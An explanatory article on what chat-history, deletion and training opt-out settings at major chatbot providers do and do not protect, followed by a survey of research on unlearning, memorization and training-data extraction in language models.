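# What chat history opt-outs protect against in commercial language model services

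## What happens to a message sent to a chatbot

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use large language models, programs that write by predicting what text is likely to come next. The chatbots run on their providers' computers, so a message must reach the provider before the chatbot can answer. The provider then holds a copy of the message, along with data about who sent it and when.

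Since 2023 the large providers have offered settings and contract terms that limit what they do with these copies. Temporary chat keeps a conversation out of the visible history and out of training. Customers can use the training opt-out to instruct the provider not to train its models on their conversations. Users can also delete chats. Some businesses can obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a contract under which the provider stores no customer content (prompts, files and answers) after answering, with listed exceptions. These controls affect different copies of a message at different points in the provider's systems.

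For example, a hospital administrator has to summarize a 400-word incident report for the board. The report describes a medication error and gives the patient's name, the ward and the date. She pastes all of it into ChatGPT on her personal account and asks for a one-paragraph summary.

### The path of the message

Her browser encrypts the text before sending it, so someone listening in on the hospital's wireless network would pick up only scrambled data. In commitments dated January 8, 2026, OpenAI promises its business customers encryption in transit and on its disks. The provider still has access to the text because it has to decrypt it to process it. According to OpenAI's documentation of November 2026, equipment run by a contractor, the network company Cloudflare, decrypts requests sent to the US and European addresses of OpenAI's programming interface (API).

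A chatbot provider receives metadata with each message. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* of August 24, 2026, lists the network address, browser type, date and time, and features used. Even if OpenAI deleted the message immediately, it could still know that the account sent something from a hospital's network on a Tuesday morning.

The application then saves the report and the answer to her account. This copy appears in her sidebar and, under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (November 2026), stays there until she deletes it. Anyone signed in to her account can read it, which may include the next person to use a shared ward computer. Some OpenAI staff and contractors can also read it. In October 2026, OpenAI said they might do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models if the user has not opted out. The company logs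 every access.

Copies of what she shared may also exist outside the chat. If she had attached the report as a file, ChatGPT could have saved it separately, and deleting the chat would not delete the file. The Memory feature can also use a regular chat to create notes for later conversations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* (October 2026).

To write the summary, the server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, here a little over 500 of them) and runs them through the model on graphics processors. This does not change the model, which keeps nothing of the report once the answer is finished. If she asks a follow-up question, the application has to supply the earlier text again. For API requests, though, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results on the server for up to 24 hours to avoid computing them twice. These results are arrays of numbers rather than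 text.

Meanwhile, separate programs called safety classifiers score the text for signs of misuse. This is the automated part of abuse monitoring, and a human may follow it up. OpenAI's monitoring logs for its API can contain the prompt, the response and the classifier's output, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists retention periods of up to two years for the text of a flagged consumer chat and up to seven years for the classifier scores. A description of a drug overdose on a ward is plausibly more likely to be flagged than a description of a broken lift, but no provider publishes enough about its thresholds to confirm this.

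OpenAI's backups may keep a file from an organization's ChatGPT library for up to 30 days after the file expires or a user deletes it. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that Google's encrypted backups can last up to six months.

Outside contractors may also receive the text. OpenAI sends selected portions of users' content to service providers for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label examples. Google's reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats. Google promises in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026) to disconnect each chat from the user's account before a contractor receives it. That step protects the administrator much more than the patient, whose name is in the body of the report. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes her own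 copy.

The last copy goes into a training set. By default, OpenAI may use conversations from personal accounts to train later models. It first takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (June 2026), but it does not promise to remove every name.

### What training does to the weights

A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that together determine which token it predicts next. Training adjusts them. Suppose the incident report is in the training set and the model has reached the patient's first name. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the patient's real surname gets, say, one chance in 50,000. The training program turns this into an error score, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 10.8. At one chance in 100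 the loss would be 4.6. The program then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate is a small number that keeps each step short, so one step makes the surname only a little more probable after that first name in that kind of sentence. The program then moves on to other text. The report leaves a slight shift in a great many of the model's numbers, not a document that an engineer could find and erase. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) describes this influence as spread over multiple layers and attention heads, the model's internal components.

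Nobody can simply subtract the shift afterwards, because every later training step started from the weights that earlier steps had left, so the message's effect has mixed with the effects of everything that came after it. Deleting the source record therefore does not establish that its influence has gone. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data deletion, which removes the record, from parametric unlearning, which tries to remove the record's influence by changing the weights.

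Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, hold that a model has unlearned a message only if it is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without that message. They add that an exact match is rarely attainable for large models. Retraining without the message is generally infeasible at this scale, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Developers can instead train a model to refuse questions about the message's contents, but this suppresses the answer without removing the message's influence on the model. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which paraphrased questions or a small amount of further training brought supposedly forgotten material back.

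A provider can leave the report out of its next model much more easily than it can remove it from one already trained. Anthropic promises roughly that if a consumer deletes a chat, the company will not use it in future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Training on the report does not mean that a stranger could type the patient's first name and get the surname. One report among billions of documents normally changes the weights very little, and whether anyone could extract it depends on memorization, a model's capacity to reproduce particular passages of its training data.

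### Five promises

If the administrator asks whether her chat is "private", she might mean any of five things:

- the provider hides the chat from view
- the provider does not train on it
- the provider deletes it
- nobody at the provider reads it
- the provider gives it to nobody outside

Each of them can hold while the other four fail.

Some ChatGPT accounts offer locked chats, which do not appear in the sidebar, in search or in previews. Suppose a user locks a chat containing a report and changes no other settings. A colleague glancing at her screen will not see the report. But according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* (November 2026), the locked chat remains saved and her training setting still applies to it. So OpenAI may train on the report, an employee may open it, and an annotation contractor may receive it.

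If the user turns on the training opt-out instead, the report stays in the sidebar and in OpenAI's storage. Staff who investigate abuse can read it, and OpenAI can hand it over in response to a subpoena. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats even if users had deleted them. The order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete those chats, but OpenAI told consumers that it did not change their control over training.

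Of the protections on offer, deletion comes closest to including another, because a deleted chat also disappears from the sidebar. But deletion can't undo earlier access or use, even if OpenAI erases every stored copy as promised. If a report stayed in a chat for two months before the user deleted it, a colleague may already have seen it, an OpenAI employee may have read it, a contractor may have labeled it, and a training run may have used it.

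OpenAI's staff may well never open the report, since ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025 and most conversations presumably go unread. Even unread, the report can be visible in her history, remain in storage, and pass through an automated pipeline into a training set. It can also leave the company, because OpenAI's August 2026 policy allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a sale or bankruptcy.

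Even if OpenAI never gives the report to a contractor, court or buyer, its own employees could read it, and the company could train on it and keep it visible for as long as the account exists.

### One switch for history and training

People tend to merge these promises partly because the first control OpenAI put in ChatGPT's settings combined them. On April 25, 2023, OpenAI let users turn off chat history. Conversations started with history off did not appear in the sidebar, and OpenAI did not train on them. It kept them for 30 days and reviewed them only when needed to check for abuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) confirms the date. CPO Magazine's *ChatGPT Adds Ability to Turn Off Chat History* attributes the change to pressure from privacy advocates and regulators, most notably Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and notes that earlier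 conversations remained available for training.

A user who wanted to reread old chats therefore also had to leave the training switch on. OpenAI had a separate opt-out process, but BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* describes having to hunt for it.

For a year and five days, a single ChatGPT setting controlled both chat history and training. On April 30, 2024, OpenAI announced on X that Free and Plus users could see their history whether or not they allowed training. *ChatGPT、学習「オフ」でもチャット履歴を利用可能に* (Impress Watch, 2024), a Japanese news report from the following day, reproduces the post and adds that temporary chat started at the same time. A temporary chat is kept out of both history and training, though OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days. The main switch now controls only training. Turning it off does not hide or delete chats, although users who know only the 2023 version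 might expect it to.

### Which account she used

So far the administrator has used a personal account. As of November 2026, OpenAI's defaults depend on how she accesses the model.

| Way in | Does OpenAI train on chats by default? | Who controls that | Where the report stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, signed out | Yes | The user, separately in each browser | In no account history |
| Free, Plus or Pro account | Yes | The user, once for the whole account | In her history until she deletes it |
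| Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspace | No | The organization, which can opt in | In her history, subject to the workspace's retention rules |
| API | No, since March 1, 2023 | The organization, which can opt in | In monitoring logs for up to 30 days, plus whatever the chosen feature stores |

Paying for a personal OpenAI account does not change the training default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Mireshghallah and Li record that until September 2025 Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats unless they had reported the material to it, and that it then gave existing users until September 28 to opt out.

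Signed-out use is awkward for a hospital with shared computers, because the chat history setting a user chooses in one browser does not carry over to the next machine. Google handles signed-out use of Gemini under its general privacy policy, not the Gemini notice, which sets specific retention periods.

A managed workspace settles whether chats are used for training, but it can also give the employer access to them. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* (November 2026), the organization's administrators may be able to access, export, retain or delete what staff type. In the smaller Business plan, colleagues do not automatically see one another's chats, but according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* (November 2026), workspace owners can export a member's data where that option is available. Google lets Workspace administrators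 have conversations deleted automatically after a period such as three or 18 months, or keep them indefinitely. If an employer verifies its web domain with OpenAI, an account that an employee opened with a work address may come under the employer's management, and the employer may then gain access to the data in it.

The API serves software developers, so the administrator would use it only indirectly, through a records system or documentation tool that sends her text to a model. How long the report is kept depends on application state, the data a service stores to make a feature work. OpenAI's audio transcription feature stores nothing, while its conversations feature keeps the text until the developer deletes it. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, with exceptions that it lists in *How long do you store my organization's data?* Retention terms also depend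 on the model. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic requires 30-day retention from businesses that want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The administrator sees none of these terms on her screen and has no setting to change. The software vendor agreed to them and may keep its own logs.

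## The training opt-out and its exceptions

The hospital administrator can opt out of having OpenAI train on her chats by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls in ChatGPT's settings. In August 2026 OpenAI promised not to train its models on a user's "new conversations" after the user opts out. OpenAI may still use the text for other purposes, and the promise has exceptions, at least one of which the administrator could trigger with a single click.

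The terms for personal accounts at four of the other large companies compare as follows. They come from OpenAI (November 2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google (October 2026) and Microsoft (August 2026). Meta's come from a November 2025 report by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

| Chatbot | Trains by default? | Where the control is | What opting out covers | Exceptions |
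|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Settings, Data controls | New conversations | Rated conversations; Daybreak sessions; separate switches for voice and Codex environments |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Privacy settings | Chats and coding sessions | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Gemini Apps activity, "Keep activity" | Future chats, which also leave the history | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of chats; anonymized data |
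| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes, outside six countries | Privacy, with separate switches for text and voice | Future conversations | Product improvement, advertising and safety uses continue |
| Meta AI | Yes | None for US users | Nothing | Not applicable |

Google's switch also controls history, much as ChatGPT's did in 2023. With Keep activity off, future chats no longer appear in the user's activity, and Gemini loses its connection to Google Workspace, which includes email and documents. So a user who wants to reread old chats and use Gemini to search her inbox has to leave training on, or start a temporary chat whenever she types something sensitive.

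Microsoft's opt-out is narrower. It keeps future conversations out of the training of generative AI models, but Microsoft may still use them for "other general product or system improvements", advertising, security and compliance. A user can't easily tell where product improvement ends and training begins. According to its Microsoft Copilot privacy FAQ of August 2026, Microsoft does not train on the chats of people who are signed out, signed-in users under 18, or users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. Signing out therefore protects a Copilot user from training, while OpenAI trains on signed-out ChatGPT conversations by default. Microsoft's original announcement, *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, also excluded the European Economic Area "until further notice", but the August 2026 FAQ no longer lists it.

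Americans who talk to Meta AI have no training opt-out, according to PolitiFact. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the site that without a federal law on privacy and AI training, people have no standardized legal right to opt out. Advice about Meta's forms conflicts. In July 2026 AARP, the US organization for older people, suggested objecting through a Meta form about third-party information, but warned that Meta does not have to agree. PolitiFact had already concluded that what appears to be the same form only lets people report answers containing someone's personal information. *Meta Uses Your Data for AI Training*, from the Belgian technology site Itdaily, describes another form, which Meta emailed to Facebook and Instagram users who might want to object. Conversations with Meta AI were among the data Meta planned to collect. AARP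 also mentions a command, /reset-ai, that deletes the AI's copy of a chat but does not affect future chats.

### How training became the default

King and colleagues at Stanford found that six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, based on the companies' own written statements. They chose the six because all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The sample did not include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so a hospital whose staff use Grok would need to read xAI's terms itself.

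The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to collect any documents that appeared during sign-up or in the settings. This gave them 28 documents. They then labeled passages by hand, using categories mainly from California's consumer privacy law, plus some from European law and some they created for training data. A second team member reviewed each person's labels. They chose not to use language models for this because they worried about errors.

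The study is good evidence of what a careful reader could learn in 2025, but weaker evidence of what the companies did. Its finding about Amazon's default rests on a notice inside the Nova chatbot, because Amazon's written policies did not discuss AI training. The study's summary table marks that default as not specified. The study is also inconsistent about Google. The text groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way to opt out, but the table lists one for Google. Google's current notice supports the table.

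King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on minors' chats. Google did so for 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted teenagers but did not explain how they treated teenagers' data, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on it by default. The inference about OpenAI has held up fairly well. In August 2026 the company described controls that let parents manage whether it may train on conversations from linked teen accounts, which would be unnecessary if it excluded teenagers. Anthropic barred under-18s but did not check ages.

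King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. They also found that all six companies seemed to keep at least some chat data with no end date, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

They also criticize the name of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone," for presenting the choice as a favor to others, and compare it to a design trick known as guiltshaming. They expect few people to opt out unless a company prompts them or makes it easy, since most people never change a default. They recommend that the law require companies to ask first.

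Some of their findings are already out of date. In 2025 they recorded that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, and in December 2025 Microsoft still promised this regardless of a user's privacy settings. By August 2026, its FAQ listed uploaded images and files as training data for users who had not opted out. Microsoft says it first removes names, addresses and sensitive personal data, and blurs faces. A user who checked the policy in December and had not opted out might not have known that a discharge letter uploaded the following August could be used for training.

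Anthropic made the largest change in August 2025, when it announced the end of its policy of not training on consumers' chats by default. Its earlier *Privacy Policy* had made exceptions for reported material, users who opted in, and conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business, government, education or API customers. Existing users had to make a choice in a pop-up window to keep using Claude after a deadline, which the company moved from September 28 to October 8, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

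Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. She works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in the terms of online services. Both descriptions are partly right. Everyone did have to choose, but the consumer terms let Anthropic train on chats "unless you opt out", so training is the default. Those who agreed also accepted a retention period of five years instead of 30 days.

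The new terms cover "new or resumed" chats, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the data it uses includes the entire related conversation. If a Claude user discussed a patient in 2024, allowed training in 2025 and reopened that chat in 2026 to ask one more question, Anthropic could therefore use the whole chat.

### What the switch leaves open

Under the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a user who has opted out can still make a conversation available for training by rating an answer. If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The version of OpenAI's help page dated March 13, 2026, did not include this exception for personal accounts, but the version published in June did. Outsiders can't know whether the company changed its practice or only its wording.

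Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's email address or other ID before using it. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat. Google's exception is wider: when a user who has turned off Keep activity sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats as context, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, and trained teams review it. A user who means to report one answer may therefore share up to a day of chats.

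Business accounts do not remove this risk entirely. Anthropic promises commercial customers not to train on their data by default, but it makes an exception for feedback and bug reports (*Is my data used for model training?*, commercial version). OpenAI gives API customers more control, because an account owner has to enable feedback sharing before members of the organization can send any. After that, according to OpenAI, a member who clicks thumbs down in its testing tool can share the conversation up to that point, including files.

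Safety review is a second exception at Anthropic, and users cannot opt out of it. Under the Anthropic consumer terms, the company will train on flagged material to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". Its help page describes a narrower use, training models for the Safeguards team, which enforces the rules. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic used flagged chats to improve its abuse detection and not the models themselves. Safety research is a broader category than abuse detection, and because the terms are the contract, they are the better guide to the most the company may do.

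OpenAI's newest exception is for cybersecurity work. Its Daybreak programs give approved people access to models that refuse fewer security requests, such as requests to analyze malicious software. OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models, even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's setting still applies outside those sessions.

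Few people will come across this by accident. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, individuals must be adults and apply for access, and in the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the setting for reduced refusals is off by default. But those who use it tend to have sensitive material. A hospital security analyst who uses his own account to investigate a break-in might paste in server logs with patient names and details of a weakness that the hospital hasn't fixed. He may have opted out of training months earlier and reasonably believe that his chats won't be used for it.

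The ordinary opt-out covers Codex tasks, but a separate Codex setting called "Include environments" controls whether OpenAI may also train on additional context from the environments Codex works in. OpenAI warns that neither the ChatGPT switch nor its privacy portal changes that setting. Voice mode also has a separate control for training.

Google does not train on audio, video or shared screens from Gemini unless users allow it. Transcripts of the same spoken conversations fall under the Keep activity setting, so Google may train on the words even when it does not train on the recording.

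### Three hard cases

Suppose the administrator has opted out of training, and ChatGPT's summary of the incident report gives the wrong dose. She clicks thumbs down because of one number, but OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation, including the patient's name, the ward and the date. If she had used Claude, Anthropic would have detached her email address from the chat. Anthropic also promises in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* to filter or obscure sensitive data. Detaching her email address does nothing for the patient, but the filtering may help if it recognizes the patient's name. She could have avoided this by typing the correct dose into the chat and asking for a new summary instead of clicking thumbs down.

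In the second case she never rates anything, but a colleague who has not opted out pastes the same report into his own account. Her setting does nothing about his copy. The opt-out belongs to an account, and the companies offer no way to attach it to a document or a patient. Suppose five members of staff handle the report, all of them paste it into personal accounts, and each has an 80% chance of having opted out, independently of the others. The chance that all five have done so is

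0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so with probability of about 67% at least one copy is open to training. The figures are invented, and real colleagues probably influence one another's habits, but a hospital that relies on individual settings needs nearly everyone to get them right. The patient has no setting at all. A workspace that the hospital manages avoids this problem, provided that staff use it.

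The third case is someone who opts out after a year of daily use. OpenAI promises to leave new conversations out of training, and Google's and Microsoft's promises also cover only future ones. These promises do not require them to leave out last year's chats, and OpenAI cannot remove those chats from a model it has already trained. Archiving old chats does not keep them out of later models. She has to delete them, and even then the protection depends on how the company deletes. If she opts out in March and adds a question to a chat she began in January, OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether the added part counts as a new conversation, so it is safer to start another chat.

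### Memory, advertising and studies of many chats

Even when a company keeps its training promise in full, it may use the same conversations for other things.

The most familiar of these is the Memory feature, which OpenAI keeps separate from the training setting. With training off and Memory on, ChatGPT can still mention in one chat something the user typed in another. This doesn't reveal anything to other users, but it can be awkward on a shared screen. Even with Memory off, OpenAI may use limited context in rare, high-risk situations to help ChatGPT respond more safely. Microsoft also keeps the two settings separate, and it designs Copilot not to personalize answers using health information, except in Copilot Health. Google makes no such exclusion and warns that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats.

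The companies differ most over advertising. Microsoft may use Copilot conversations for advertising even if users have opted out of training. Separate settings let them refuse personalized ads, or keep the ads but stop Microsoft from basing them on their chats. OpenAI has ad controls in places where ChatGPT shows ads. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. As of July 2026, Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads.

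Companies also study conversations in bulk. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system it built for this. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Another program groups the summaries by subject, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private details. Analysts can see topics such as "help with developing web applications", and how common each one is, without opening a chat.

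For the incident report, Clio might produce a group called "summarizing medical incident reports for hospital managers". The patient would not appear in it unless the first model failed to leave the name out and every later check missed it. Analysts would learn that hospital staff are using Claude for this purpose, which the hospital itself may not know.

The training setting does not control whether a conversation goes into such a study. Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from its Free and Pro plans. Axios reported that same month that Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only with permission, so most of those users had presumably never agreed to training. In the October 2026 notice, Google warns that Gemini settings do not control the processing of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. Microsoft can go beyond statistics and have outside research organizations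 help it review Copilot conversation logs, for instance to understand how people look for extremist content.

Clio-style analysis exposes much less about a person than a reviewer reading her chat would. But the company must still have the full text and run a model over it, so vague final statistics will not reassure anyone whose duty of confidentiality forbids that.

### Can anyone check?

There are good reasons to think that the large providers mostly honor the opt-out, and the strongest is legal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its published privacy promises. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the commission made companies delete personal information they had used to train AI systems, along with the algorithms. A large developer would lose far more by deleting a model than it could gain from the extra chats. When the study appeared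 in 2025, though, the commission had not acted against a large language model developer over privacy.

Companies also have fairly little incentive to secretly train on the conversations of users who opt out. If one user in ten opts out, and those users chat as much as everyone else, doing so would give a company only about 11% more chat data. The company would risk its reputation with business customers, whose contracts depend on similar promises, and many engineers would have to keep the secret.

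Anthropic offers customers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an independent accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These audits make carelessness less likely, but their scope varies, and an audit that tests who can log in to a database may not test whether opted-out chats stayed out of a training set. The consumer contract gives users a claim if Anthropic breaks its promise, but it limits the company's total liability to $100 or six months of the user's fees, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows, so few people would sue.

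Users cannot confirm any of this themselves. California now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among its sources, in datasets of trillions of tokens. The summary does not show whether a particular account's chats were included. King and colleagues had expected little from the law because it asks only for high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

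As an experiment, she could opt out, type an invented sentence into a chat, and ask next year's model to complete it. If the model did so, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had trained on the chat. But if it failed, she would learn almost nothing, because models seldom reproduce a sentence that appeared only once in their training data.

Wheeler's project can show when a company rewrites its promise, but not what happens on the company's servers. A breach of that promise would most likely come to light through an employee who reports it, a regulator with access to internal records, or a lawsuit. An honest mistake, such as a software fault that stops the setting from working for one group of accounts, might never be discovered if the company doesn't look for it.

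When users allow training, Anthropic separates their chats from their user IDs before using them. This protects users' privacy from Anthropic's own staff, but it also makes it even harder to check whether opt-outs are honored. If a chat were included by mistake, the company might struggle to find out whose it was, and the user would have no way to identify it.

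## What models memorize from their training data

If OpenAI trains on the administrator's incident report, someone might be able to extract the patient's name from a later model. The training opt-out addresses this risk more directly than any other setting. The risk is small for a report that appears once among trillions of words. It grows if the text is repeated, the model is larger, or the provider uses the text late in training.

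### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a model to write out a passage that it has memorized. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorization as a fact about a model's weights and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model can therefore have memorized passages that nobody manages to extract.

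Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in the training set. Anyone who tries it must already have a copy of the record, so they would not learn what the incident report contains. They might learn that somebody had put the report into ChatGPT, which could matter in a disciplinary case.

A short match is weak evidence of memorization, because a model that writes "the nurse gave the wrong dose" may only have learned how such sentences usually go. Cooper explains that researchers by convention require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, to count as evidence of memorization. This threshold works well for books, but the part of the incident report that could hurt the patient is a two-word name, so a hospital also needs a measure for short secrets.

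### Two ways to put a number on it

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced such a measure, exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They planted canaries, which are invented secrets such as random numbers, in a model's training text. They then estimated how highly the trained model ranked the true secret among all the secrets it could have been:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

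A nine-digit patient number has 10⁹ possible values, or about 30 bits. If the model ranks the true number 1,000th, the number's exposure is 30 − 10 = 20 bits. Someone guessing in the model's order would reach it on the 1,000th guess, while someone guessing at random would need about 500 million guesses on average. At rank 1, the exposure is the full 30 bits and the first guess is correct. A model that had never seen the number would typically rank it somewhere in the middle, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

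For longer passages, researchers ask how often the model would write the passage out. If it does so with probability q on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance (q) of producing a passage on each try, it needs about 69,000 tries for even odds of producing it at least once. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate q without running the model thousands of times. They multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token of the passage. If every token in a 50-token passage has a 90% chance, the whole passage has a chance of about 0.5%. They count a passage as extracted when q is at least 0.1%, the level at which about 700 tries give even odds.

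Both calculations make extraction look easier than it is. Someone who wants a page of a novel can check each answer against a printed copy, but someone who wants the patient's name would have 69,000 answers, many containing plausible names, and no way to tell which was real. The standard test also gives the model the 50 tokens just before the passage, and a stranger who has the first half of the incident report already knows most of what is confidential in it.

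### Repetition, size and context

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that models reproduce more of a text if it appears more often in the training data, if the model is larger, and if the prompt includes more of the preceding text. The effect of repetition is unsurprising, since each additional copy of a text pushes the weights in the same direction.

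A newer paper, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), tested models with about 3 billion weights on old books. It also found that models memorized a text only after it appeared repeatedly in their training data, and that each extra repetition increased memorization less than the one before. The paper attributes the low memorization rates partly to the models' modest size.

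In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted verbatim training text from ChatGPT. Commercial chatbots seldom continue a passage when given its opening words, which is the standard test for memorization, and this had made them seem safer than the research models used in most experiments. Cooper explains that this behavior is a side effect of training them to act like assistants. A chatbot may therefore pass the test and still have memorized the text.

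### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated at each position how likely each model was to produce the last 50 tokens given the first 50.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the book.

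Commercial chatbots can also reproduce text from books in their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the same novel from four of them in August and September 2025. They got 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They made no attempt to get around Gemini's or Grok's safeguards. These are the best results from tests on eleven copyrighted books, which the team chose mainly because Llama had memorized them heavily. Most attempts recovered 10% or less.

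A bestseller is close to the worst case for memorization. The web has many copies of it and quotations from it, whereas the incident report might appear once. Repetition probably explains most of the difference, although Cooper and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others.

Models reproduce much less training text when users aren't trying to extract it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied three models whose complete training data is public, so every answer could be checked against it. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, at most 3 answers in 10,000 were copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as they did with those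 openings, but most of it was software licenses, code and templates.

### How much fits in the weights

A model is far smaller than its training data, which limits how much of that data it can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (model weight). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts.

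Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 3.6 bits each, its weights could store 28.8 billion bits, or

28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per training token

The incident report is a little over 500 tokens long, so its equal share of the model's capacity would be about one bit, but the patient's nine-digit number alone needs 30 bits. The model therefore cannot have memorized most of its training data. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize less of any particular text once the data exceeds their capacity, because they begin to learn general patterns instead.

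Llama's ability to recite a novel shows that models do not divide their capacity equally among training records. The average is therefore reassuring about a typical record, but much less so about an unusual one.

Membership inference is also hard on average. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to compare how models respond to records they had and hadn't trained on. They measured how often the attack rated a training record above an outside one, which guessing would do half the time. When the models trained on their data once, as is common in large training runs, the attack was right less than 70% of the time at every model size. On one small model, using half as much data and training on it twice raised the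 attack's success from 62% to 74%.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily someone could extract a record and how easily they could tell that it was in the training set. So a failed membership test does not show that a record is safe from extraction.

### Training on chats

Developers first pre-train a model on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well.

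Chats are most likely to enter training at its later stages. OpenAI says in an August 2025 overview of its privacy safeguards that it uses feedback from users whose settings allow it in reinforcement learning. Mireshghallah and Li consider memorization a real risk at these stages because the datasets are smaller, the model may see each example several times, and little further training follows to weaken the effect.

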